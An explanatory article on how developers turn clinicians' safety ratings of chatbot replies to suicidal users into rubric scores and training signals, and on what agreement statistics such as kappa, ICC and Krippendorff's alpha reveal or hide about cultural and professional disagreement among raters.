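# When expert raters disagree across cultures about what a safe AI response is

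## How do expert judgments become a safety score?

Companies that build AI chatbots ask doctors, psychologists and other professionals to judge whether the chatbots' answers are safe, and use these judgments to compare models and train new ones. Conversations about suicide show why these judgments matter. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. More than 170 clinicians supported the company's work on such conversations, some by writing ideal responses and some by rating the safety of the models' responses. They came from a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries.

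Clinicians do not always agree, though. In 71% to 77% of cases, OpenAI's experts agreed on whether a response was desirable. Some of the disagreement probably comes from carelessness or vague wording, and some may come from the country or profession in which a clinician learned what good care looks like. Whatever the cause, a developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's judgments into one score, label or training signal. When clinicians disagree about what good care is, the choice of rule also determines whose idea of good care counts.

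### One answer and its score

An invented case makes the steps easier to follow. Late at night, a 19-year-old tells a chatbot that she thinks about dying, has no plan, and is afraid her parents will find out. The chatbot answers warmly, gives her the number of a crisis line and urges her to tell her family. It never says that it is an AI, though referring her to trained counsellors implies that it is not a counsellor itself.

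To grade this answer, a team needs a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points attached. A rater, meaning anyone who grades responses, marks each criterion as met or not met, or rates it on a scale. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks everything down into yes-or-no statements. The small rubric below is atomic, and both the case and the points are invented.

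| Criterion | Points | Mark | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a route to urgent help | +8 | met | 8 |
| Urges her to involve her family | +4 | met | 4 |
| Says that it is an AI and not a professional | +3 | not met | 0 |
| Tells her that she is overreacting | −6 | not met | 0 |

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, give the usual formula. Add up the points of every criterion that the response meets, negative ones included, and divide by the total of the positive points:

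$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i z_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

$p_i$ is the number of points on criterion $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The answer scores (8 + 4) / (8 + 4 + 3) = 12/15, or 0.80. If it had also told her that she was overreacting, it would have scored 6/15, or 0.40. A response that only told her she was overreacting would score −0.40.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, works this way. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the protocol, in which points run from −10 to 10 and a single conversation can score below zero. The evaluator averages the scores of all the conversations, weighting each equally, and clips the average to the range from 0 to 1. With 5,000 conversations, a disagreement over whether her conversation deserves 0.80 or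 1.00 shifts the average by 0.00004. The disagreement matters if it recurs in the same direction across hundreds of conversations, as we should expect when raters hold different standards rather than just making mistakes.

### Why competent clinicians could differ

Even the criterion that seems easiest to judge, whether the response gives a route to urgent help, depends on where the user lives, because a crisis number helps only if it connects there. One of OpenAI's sample answers gives 988 and says it is for people in the United States. If a response gave only "988", a rater who pictures the user in Lahore could fairly mark the criterion as not met, and would change the mark on learning that she lives in Ohio.

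Psychiatrists have disagreed over a criterion very close to whether the answer "says that it is an AI". In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental health messages, and then interviewed them. One gave high marks for boundaries only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. On the invented rubric, the answer scores 0.80 under the stricter reading and 1.00 under the more lenient one. The psychiatrists had similar training and had attended the same 90-minute calibration session, so experts can disagree in this way even when they don't come from different countries.

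The family criterion is harder. She has said that she is afraid of her parents finding out, and the answer urges her to tell them anyway. Advice written for the public already differs on a related point. *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines for depression* reports that a Chinese expert panel wanted helpers to contact the family when a person refuses professional help or is at risk of self-harm. In similar circumstances, the experts behind the guidelines for English-speaking countries recommended public services, such as a GP, the police or a crisis team. One explanation in the study is that people in China regard mental illness as a family issue. Another is that families have to step in because community services are lacking. A clinician rating the answer who turns to the family only because services are lacking would reconsider if told of a good clinic nearby, while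 one who sees illness as a family matter would not. Lu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines*, likewise cite health systems alongside culture and language as reasons to adapt suicide guidelines for China.

Views on involving the family don't divide neatly by region either. Ruan, Qian and Lin (2026), writing from Wenzhou in China, argue in *The imperative for culturally specific suicide prevention models beyond the Western gaze* that leaving the family out can isolate an East Asian patient. They want clinicians to negotiate a "family safety pact" early on, but they also warn that some families are places of conflict or abuse. In *Exploring the feasibility and acceptability of DIALOG+*, a pilot study in India and Pakistan, clinicians feared that caregivers who were left out would disengage, while participants in both countries said a patient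 facing abuse might not speak freely in front of a caregiver. In *Help-seeking experiences of young people of culturally and/or linguistically diverse (CALD) backgrounds*, young people from minority backgrounds in Melbourne said that telling a parent about suicidal thoughts can bring punishment where the community sees such thoughts as misbehaviour or a sin.

Professional confidentiality rules can also affect how clinicians score this criterion. According to *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy lets a therapist disclose a client's suicidal thoughts only when there is "immediate and serious danger". *Non-disclosing youth* describes a similar threshold for psychologists in Australia, the United States and the UK, and widespread confusion about when it has been met. The chatbot discloses nothing itself, so these rules don't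 strictly apply. But a clinician who has worked under them for years may well dislike an answer that presses an adult to tell her parents about her suicidal thoughts when she has no plan to act on them.

*Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* explains that researchers cannot feasibly assign friends and relatives at random to different ways of helping a suicidal person. An experiment is therefore unlikely to settle which works best, so the guidance rests on what experts agree on.

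The wording of the family criterion in the table leaves little room to argue about the mark, since the answer does urge her. Clinicians could still dispute whether that deserves points. Suppose a second team replaces the criterion with "urges her to tell her family without asking whether that is safe", at −4. The same answer now scores (8 − 4) / (8 + 3), or 0.36, even though nobody has misread it. If a team instead writes "involves the family appropriately", the dispute shifts from the points to whether the answer meets the criterion.

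### Experts, cultures and professional traditions

An expert rater is someone a developer has chosen for their professional training. That training does not establish that the person is good at judging a chatbot's text, which is a new task for everybody. Jafari and colleagues observe that the existing frameworks for assessing risk suit clinicians who follow a patient over time, and do not translate directly to rating one turn of dialogue. Lay raters have no such training, so a finding about them is at most a hint about clinicians.

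As an explanation of why raters differ, culture means the expectations a group shares about matters such as who should know that someone is ill, what brings shame on a household, and how far grown children must answer to their parents. Members hold these expectations to different degrees and argue about them. A professional tradition is what a discipline, a school of therapy or a licensing body teaches its members to regard as good practice. Traditions differ even within a single health service. In *Everyday ethics of suicide care*, a survey of mental health care providers, nurses' odds of having regular or occasional difficulty over suicidal people's confidentiality were about six times those of psychologists.

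Culture and tradition can also conflict within one person. In *Clinicians' experiences of obtaining informed consent for research and treatment*, clinicians from three Pakistani cities described families deciding together on a patient's behalf, and a professional oath that required clinicians to uphold the patient's own autonomy. Such a clinician could mark the family criterion either way, depending on which obligation they weighed more heavily at the time.

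Country is easier to record than culture or tradition, so it often stands in for both, but it is only a rough proxy. Families in *Exploring the preferences of multiple stakeholder groups for family involvement* reported that some cultures within Canada expect far more parental involvement in an adult child's life than the Canadian mainstream does. *Cultural and Religious Variation in Attitudes to Young People Consenting* found social, cultural and religious differences within the UK over the age at which young people may consent to treatment. OpenAI's figure of 60 countries counts where its clinicians have practised, which may not be where they grew up or trained.

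### Five places where judgments merge

Developers merge clinicians' judgments when they choose the rubric's criteria, set the points, collect raters' marks on responses, train an LLM grader, and train a reward model. An LLM grader is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that applies the rubric in place of a human rater. A reward model learns from human judgments to score responses, and developers use its scores to train another model.

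The choice of criteria leaves the least record of any step. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) present a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. They write that "curation is not a neutral process" and that curators seldom document their choices, and they opened their own draft to comment for 60 days. Their rubric covers whether the chatbot asks clarifying questions about the risk. The invented rubric in the table above leaves this out, so an answer could ask the 19-year-old nothing without losing points. In the version of VERA-MH that Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested with clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, failing to clarify a potential risk counts as "High Potential for Harm".

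Some teams screen out contested criteria on purpose. For *PRBench*, a benchmark for law and finance, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) told their experts to write criteria that a majority of readers would agree on when looking at a response. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and an independent expert later endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. This is sensible if the aim is consistent grading, but it also discourages the kind of criteria that clinicians from different backgrounds would disagree about. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) go further and remove experts from the drafting. Three language models each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question, and a criterion is kept only if all three proposed something equivalent.

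Setting the points involves considerable individual discretion. The experts in *Xpertbench* (2026) assign 1 to 10 points by professional judgment, and at least one more expert from the same field reviews the result. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each criterion but set the weights themselves, at 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important" and 0.3 for "optional". In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) give equal weight to all 30 criteria that physicians in China wrote for each case, and they acknowledge that this ignores how much more dangerous some errors are than others. VERA-MH doesn't use points. The most severe problem within a dimension determines its rating, and the rubric classes a failure to disclose AI status as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". The stricter psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues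 would presumably have rated that failure as more severe.

A majority vote is a common way to combine several people's ratings of the same response. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, which gave 450 sets of three ratings. About a quarter of the sets split two to one, and the majority's rating became the consensus. The researchers then measured their LLM grader against that consensus, so a grade that matched the outvoted clinician's rating counted as an error. All six clinicians in the study worked for one company, Spring Health, and trained on the rubric beforehand. That probably helped them agree, and it makes the consensus a weak guide to what clinicians elsewhere would say.

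Using an LLM grader removes the vote, but marking still requires judgment. In the current VERA-MH, the grader answers up to 35 multiple-choice questions, most of them yes-or-no, which leaves less room for interpretation but does not eliminate it. In *Autorubric* (2026), which tested research reports and not medical answers, two leading models gave the same verdict on 78.5% of 2,793 criterion judgments. A developer who swaps one grader for another therefore changes some of the marks.

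A developer can also train the grader on clinicians' marks, which merges their judgments inside the model. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on about 52,000 met-or-not-met decisions by physicians. They kept a general-purpose model, GPT-5.1, as their main grader and used the trained one as a check. A grader trained this way learns a single way of marking from many physicians, in this case ones working in Chinese hospitals, and applies it to every response.

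The reward model is the last step in turning judgments into a score. In the standard method, as Jafari and colleagues summarise it, people compare pairs of responses, their preferences train the reward model, and the reward model guides the chatbot's training. If clinicians compare the answer to the 19-year-old with one that gives the same crisis number but doesn't involve her parents, some will prefer the original and others the alternative. An ordinary reward model receives their choices without their reasons and has to give each response one number.

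The rubric score can also be used directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. Gunjal and colleagues had the model in training write 16 responses to each prompt, used an LLM to grade them, and adjusted the model towards the responses that scored better than the rest. They tried both the weighted sum described above and a single overall rating, for which the grader was given the whole rubric. The overall rating produced the strongest results, but it doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

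In the invented case, the weighted sum gives the answer that urges her to tell her family a score of 0.80 on the original rubric, and the answer that leaves her parents out a score of 0.53. On the second team's rubric, the scores are 0.36 and 0.73. A chatbot trained on the original rubric would learn to press frightened young people to talk to their parents, and one trained on the second team's would learn not to.

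## What do agreement statistics measure, and how can they mislead?

Before a developer decides how to combine clinicians' marks, it helps to know how far the clinicians agree. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same responses the same grades, usually corrected for chance or compared with the variation between responses. Researchers have dozens of formulas for it. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, tried 20 of them on four datasets. For one artificial dataset, in which four raters judge the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the results ranged from 0.04 to 0.92, where 0 should mean no agreement and 1 perfect agreement. They differ so much because the formulas define agreement differently.

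### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same grade. OpenAI's figure of 71% to 77% is probably percent agreement. The measure is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because two raters tossing coins would agree about half the time on a pass-or-fail question. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) also point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that agreement gets harder to reach as a scale gains categories, so 77% agreement is less impressive on a pass-or-fail question than on a five-point scale.

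Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of responses on which the two raters agree. $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned marks at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters mark 200 responses and agree on 154 of them, or 77%. The table compares two datasets, one in which each rater passes half the responses and one in which each passes 80%.

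| | Half pass | 80% pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass the response | 77 | 137 |
| Both fail it | 77 | 17 |
| One passes it and the other fails it | 46 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 77% | 77% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.54 | 0.28 |

If two raters each passed 80% of the responses at random, they would both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 77%, kappa is (0.77 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.28. The same 77% agreement can give a different kappa when the pass rate is different, so readers need to know the pass rate too.

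The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. In the dataset where 80% of responses pass, each rater fails 40, and the other rater fails only 17 of those 40. In the dataset where half pass, each rater fails 100, and the other fails 77 of them. A team that relies on clinicians to catch dangerous answers should worry about the 17 out of 40, which it can't work out from the 77% agreement rate alone.

Kappa tends to fall as chatbots improve and more of their answers pass, even if clinicians agree as often as before. If kappa is lower among raters in one country than in another, the reason may be that the first group graded a set with fewer bad responses.

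Hayes and Krippendorff have a different objection to kappa, which is that a difference in strictness can make raters look more reliable. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 responses. If each rater passes 60 responses and the 40 disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.17. If one rater passes 60 and the other passes only 20, all of them among the 60, they still agree on 60 responses, but kappa rises to 0.29. Raters with such different pass rates would agree less often by chance (44% of the time instead of 52%), so the same raw agreement produces a higher kappa.

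### The intraclass correlation

On a five-point scale, a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is, but plain kappa ignores this. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses, but for ratings on a scale most researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It compares how much ratings vary from one response to another with how much raters differ on the same response.

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, start by splitting each rating into an overall average, an effect of the response, an effect of the rater and a remainder. The effect of the rater is how generous that person is in general. The remainder holds whatever is peculiar to this rater's view of this response, together with chance. Each part has a variance, which measures how much it varies across the data: $V_i$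 for responses, $V_r$ for raters and $V_e$ for the remainder. There are four common forms of the ICC:

| | One rater | Average of $k$ raters |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | $\dfrac{V_i}{V_i + V_r + V_e}$ | $\dfrac{V_i}{V_i + (V_r + V_e)/k}$ |
| Consistency | $\dfrac{V_i}{V_i + V_e}$ | $\dfrac{V_i}{V_i + V_e/k}$ |

Papers often write the absolute-agreement forms as ICC(2,1) for one rater and ICC(2,k) for the average of k raters. Absolute agreement requires raters to give the same score. Consistency requires only that one rater's scores equal another's plus a constant (Koo and Li, 2016, *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*). The choice between the single-rater and average forms should match how the developer will use the ratings. If one clinician will grade each response in practice, the single-rater form is right, even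 if the reliability study used three.

The ICC also depends on which responses the raters saw, because every form has $V_i$ in the numerator. Suppose the rater variance and the remainder sum to 0.5. If the responses range from excellent to dreadful and $V_i$ is 1.0, the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67. If they all come from good models and $V_i$ is 0.1, the ICC is 0.17, even though the raters disagree just as much. Koo and Li warn about this problem, which kappa also has when the pass rate is high.

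### Two raters who agree on the order

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines $D_o$ as the disagreement observed among ratings of the same response, and $D_e$ as the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the responses. Interval alpha, the version for numerical scales, measures the disagreement between two ratings as the square of their difference. With two raters and no missing ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two ratings of a response, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference over all possible pairs of ratings in the data. Alpha also works with pass-or-fail marks, any number of raters and missing ratings, which explains much of its popularity.

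Rater A might give five of ten responses a 5 and the other five a 4, while Rater C gives the first five a 3 and the other five a 2.

| | Responses 1–5 | Responses 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 |
| Rater C | 3 | 2 |

Both raters prefer responses 1–5 to responses 6–10 by the same margin, so they agree perfectly about the order. But their ratings of each response are two points apart, so $D_o$ is 4. The 20 ratings form 190 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 500, so $D_e$ is 500/190, or about 2.63. Alpha is 1 − 4/2.63, which is −0.52.

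For the ICC, the variance between the raters' averages (4.5 and 2.5) is 2. The variance between the responses' averages (4 and 3, five of each) is 0.278, and there is no residual variance. The absolute-agreement ICC for one rater is therefore 0.278 / (0.278 + 2), or 0.12, while the consistency ICC is 0.278 / 0.278, or 1. A researcher could truthfully report −0.52, 0.12 or 1 for these ten responses.

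Rater D, who replaces C, gives responses 1–5 a 4 and responses 6–10 a 5. D is as generous as A but ranks the responses in the opposite order. For A and D, alpha is −0.90 and the consistency ICC is −1. Alpha is well below zero for both pairs of raters, so a negative alpha doesn't necessarily mean that raters rank responses in opposite orders.

A and C differ in level, meaning that one is stricter across the board, while A and D differ in order, meaning that they disagree about which responses are better. Alpha does not separate these two kinds of difference because its formula has no term for the rater. If A and C swapped their marks on any of the ten responses, alpha would stay the same. *krippendorffsalpha*, an article about software for computing the statistic, traces interval alpha to a one-way model, a statistical model with no separate rater effect. Krippendorff's label for the range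 below zero, "systematic disagreement", covers both kinds.

The same is true of pass-or-fail marks. In the example of 100 responses and 60% agreement, alpha is about 0.17 whether each rater failed half of the 40 disputed responses or one strict rater failed all of them. Counting how many of the 40 each rater failed would distinguish the two cases.

Jafari and colleagues report a negative alpha (−0.203) for their scale on boundaries and disclaimers, and comment, "When one rater scored high, others systematically scored low." The psychiatrists differed mainly in how high they scored the responses overall, because they had different ideas of how explicit a disclaimer must be. The negative alpha doesn't show that they ranked the responses in opposite ways, since the strictest of them gave a 2 to 92% of the 360 responses and so hardly ranked them at all. The disagreement is still serious, because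 whether nearly all of the responses are acceptable depends on whose standard is used.

### When does strictness matter?

Whether a level difference does any harm depends on how the developer uses the ratings. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains this with ratings of attractiveness. If raters agree on the order of the faces, it hardly matters that one gives higher marks than another when researchers only want the highest-rated faces, but it matters a lot when they want every face above a fixed score. Likewise, the difference hardly matters to a developer choosing the better of two models, provided the raters agree on the order. But a developer who releases a model only once its answers average 4 for safety would release it if A did the grading and hold it back if C did.

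This assumes a crossed design, in which every rater, or every group of raters, grades the same responses. Experts are expensive, so developers often divide the work. Suppose A grades five answers from one chatbot and C grades five equally good answers from another. The first chatbot will average about two points more, and a level difference between the raters will look like a difference in quality between the chatbots. The 2022 guidelines by ten Hove and colleagues allow for this by adding part of the rater variance back into the consistency ICC. The fewer raters the responses have in common, the larger that part is. When no two responses share a rater, the consistency and absolute-agreement forms become identical. Without any overlap, nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether a rater was harsh or had bad responses to grade.

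If clinicians in Pakistan grade one set of conversations and clinicians in Canada grade another, a gap between their average marks could come from differences between the clinicians or between the conversations.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Most studies describe their coefficient with a label such as "fair" or "good". The best-known labels come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). For the ICC, researchers often cite Koo and Li's guideline or an older one by Cicchetti, and for alpha they cite Krippendorff's own thresholds. Jafari and colleagues use Cicchetti's guideline and Krippendorff's thresholds.

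| Statistic | Guideline | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Landis and Koch | below 0 poor, 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, 0.81–1 almost perfect |
| ICC | Cicchetti | below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 or more excellent |
| ICC | Koo and Li | below 0.50 poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |
| Alpha | Krippendorff | below 0.67 too low to draw conclusions, 0.80 or more good |

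Cicchetti calls an ICC of 0.80 "excellent", but Koo and Li call it only "good" and acknowledge that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. They also advise applying the labels to the confidence interval, the range of values plausible given the data, rather than to the single estimate. In their example, the ICC of 0.932 would be "excellent" by itself, but the interval starts at 0.879, so they would call the reliability "good to excellent".

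Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans each reviewed the records of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans, and sorted the patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The Winnipeg neurologist called 56% of the Winnipeg patients certain cases, and the New Orleans neurologist called 30% of them certain. They chose the same category for 43% of these patients, and kappa was 0.21.

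Much of this looks like a level difference. When Landis and Koch counted neighbouring categories as agreement, so that "certain" matched "probable", kappa rose to 0.60 for the Winnipeg patients and from 0.30 to 0.79, or from "fair" to "substantial", for the New Orleans patients, although neither neurologist had changed a diagnosis. With only one neurologist from each city, we also can't tell whether the two cities trained their doctors differently or whether these two doctors would have differed anywhere.

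Researchers now apply these labels to many coefficients. When Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark compared 20 formulas, the label for the videotaped testimonies ranged from "slight" to "almost perfect" depending on the formula. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* more sensibly advises that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. A kappa of 0.5 might be tolerable for comparing two chatbots over thousands of conversations, where many errors cancel out. It would be alarming if a single clinician's mark decided whether a suicidal user got a particular reply.

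### What more raters can and cannot show

When agreement is poor, the usual remedy is to hire more raters and average their marks. The ICC formulas show how well this works. Set the total variance for a single rating to 1 and call the single-rater ICC $r$, so that $V_i$ is $r$ and everything that depends on the rater adds up to $1 - r$. Averaging over $k$ independent raters divides that rater-related part by $k$. The reliability of the average is then

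$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

which is the Spearman-Brown formula. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* has an example with three raters. The single-rater ICC for patient safety was 0.246, and the formula predicts about 0.49 for the average of three, which is what the study reports. With 10 such raters the average would reach 0.77, and with 30 it would reach 0.91. By Koo and Li's labels, reliability would have gone from poor to excellent without any two clinicians agreeing more than they did before.

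The mathematics is correct. A higher $r_k$ means that a second panel, chosen in the same way, would produce nearly the same averages, even if no one on either panel holds the average view.

If half of clinicians give a 5 to the answer that urges the 19-year-old to tell her family, and the other half give it a 1, a panel of 100 will usually average within 0.4 points of 3. A second panel of 100 from the same population usually will too, so the average is very stable. But on most five-point scales a 3 means something like "acceptable, with room for improvement", and none of the 200 clinicians thinks that.

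The average of 3 also depends on the mix of raters. If the next panel comes from a place where 70% of clinicians would rate the answer 1, the average drops to 2.2. Hiring more people from the first population would not have revealed this.

Some papers report only the reliability of the raters' average, which is easy to mistake for agreement. The statistic is usually Cronbach's alpha, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff consider it suitable for judging an average but not for showing how far raters agree. It equals the consistency ICC for an average, so it also ignores level differences and would be a perfect 1 for raters A and C.

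### Generalizability theory and three kinds of noise

A single coefficient can't say what raters disagree about. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, deals with this by splitting the variance into as many parts as the design allows. When raters mark every response on every criterion of a rubric, there are seven:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_i + V_r + V_c + V_{ir} + V_{ic} + V_{rc} + V_e$$

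| Part | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| Response, $V_i$ | Some answers are better than others |
| Rater, $V_r$ | Some clinicians are stricter than others on everything |
| Criterion, $V_c$ | Some criteria are easier to meet |
| Response × rater, $V_{ir}$ | Clinicians favour different answers |
| Response × criterion, $V_{ic}$ | Answers have different strengths, such as a good crisis number but cold wording |
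| Rater × criterion, $V_{rc}$ | Clinicians are strict about different things |
| Remainder, $V_e$ | One clinician's reaction to one answer on one criterion, plus chance |

The parts with a × are interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Once researchers have estimated all seven parts, they can tell which change to the design would help most. If clinicians favour different answers, averaging over more clinicians makes the ranking more stable. If they are only stricter or more lenient in general, a crossed design already gives a fair ranking, and adding raters would waste money.

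The aim is to estimate a response's universe score, the theory's term for the average score it would get from all possible raters. Someone has to decide who counts as a possible rater. Ten Hove and colleagues argue in their guidelines that researchers should almost always treat their raters as a sample from a larger population. They add that raters chosen because they were easy to recruit may not represent the population the researchers care about. Ratings from three psychiatrists at one American university can tell us something about similar psychiatrists, but using the formulas doesn't make those three a sample of the world's clinicians.

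*Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, popularized a similar division. Level noise is the difference in average strictness between judges, such as A and C. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is the difference between one person's judgments of the same case at different times, perhaps because of tiredness or mood. Level noise corresponds to $V_r$, pattern noise corresponds to the interactions that involve the rater, and occasion noise is part of the remainder.

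Pattern noise can be systematic, even though the word "noise" suggests randomness. A clinician who believes that a chatbot should never press an adult to tell her parents will mark down every answer that does so, today and next month. This is a difference of standard, a disagreement that remains when raters agree on the facts and on what the scale means. Pattern noise includes such differences along with quirks that no clinician would defend. To separate stable views from occasion noise, researchers need the same person to grade the same response twice, and few studies collect these repeat ratings.

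Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, applied these ideas to physicians' met-or-not-met marks on OpenAI's benchmark. They attribute 2.4% of the variance to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise. Attributing the whole remainder to noise goes too far, because their model has no term for the response. If one answer includes a crisis number and another doesn't, and every physician marks them accordingly, the remainder also includes the variance between those marks.

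Their other figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians who mark the same response on the same criterion differ about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no marks, the variance from disagreement is half that rate, or 0.11. The whole remainder is 0.148, so about a quarter of it is probably real difference between responses. The rest is disagreement, but no physician marked the same case twice, so nobody can say how much of it would persist if they did. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a study in which pathologists who saw the same atypical breast biopsies again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

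### Equally strict, but about different things

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried adding a physician × criterion term, which halved the variance they had attributed to the criteria. If that half went to the new term, the term accounts for about 8% of the total variance, roughly three times as much as physicians' overall strictness. These physicians seem to differ more in which criteria they apply strictly than in how strict they are overall.

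The same could be true of groups of clinicians, and a comparison of their average scores would miss it. Suppose that two groups mark the same 100 answers to messages like the 19-year-old's, on three criteria with equal points. These figures are invented:

| Criterion | Group 1 passes | Group 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a route to urgent help | 90% | 90% |
| Involves the family appropriately | 80% | 40% |
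| Makes clear that it is an AI | 40% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

The groups are equally strict on average, but they differ by 40 percentage points on two of the three criteria.

They can even agree about the total for a single answer. The original answer to the 19-year-old refers her to counsellors but never says that it comes from an AI. A clinician in group 1 might pass the answer on urgent help and family but fail it on disclosure. A clinician in group 2, who objects to the pressure to tell her family but thinks the referral is clear enough, might pass the answer on urgent help and disclosure but fail it on family. Both give it two out of three. An agreement statistic computed on the totals would show a perfect match, even though the clinicians disagree on two of the three criteria, which the same statistic would count if computed criterion by criterion.

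The balance also depends on which criteria are in the rubric. If the team drops the one about being an AI, group 1 passes 85% on average and group 2 passes 65%, so group 2 looks stricter. If the team drops the family criterion instead, the figures are reversed. Something similar happened in the study by Jafari and colleagues, where the psychiatrist who gave the lowest ratings on boundaries gave the highest on the two harm scales. This psychiatrist's overall average was about half a point below the most generous colleague's, but the gap on boundaries alone was 1.7 points.

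## How much do clinicians disagree when they grade AI answers?

Clinicians' agreement about AI answers varies widely across studies. Corrected for chance, it ranges from about 0.15, for three psychiatrists rating responses to mental health messages, to 0.77, for six clinicians at one company rating conversations about suicide. Uncorrected figures vary less. When clinicians chose between a few categories instead of rating on a scale, two of them agreed roughly 71% to 83% of the time. Much of the spread therefore seems to come from how researchers set up the grading and measured agreement. None of these studies compares clinicians from different countries, so they can't show whether country matters.

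### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues obtained the lowest figures. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks such as encouraging suicide, going along with a delusion and supporting continued drinking. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user hints that an after-work routine has become "more... elaborate", while another says outright that the hangovers are getting worse. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, giving 360 responses.

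The three psychiatrists all trained in the United States and had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience. Psychiatrist A specialises in children and adolescents, B in adults, and C in both. In the 90-minute calibration session, they went through the scales and practised on spare examples. Each then rated every response on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it.

| Scale | A's average | B's average | C's average | ICC for one rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
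|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
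| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every ICC in the table is "poor" by Cicchetti's guideline. Each pair of psychiatrists gave identical ratings only 32% to 38% of the time. But their ratings averaged only about half a point from the mean of the three. (If two raters give a 4 and the third gives a 3, the average distance is 0.44.) Most of the average ratings are also close to 4, so the responses were probably fairly similar in quality, which lowers an ICC.

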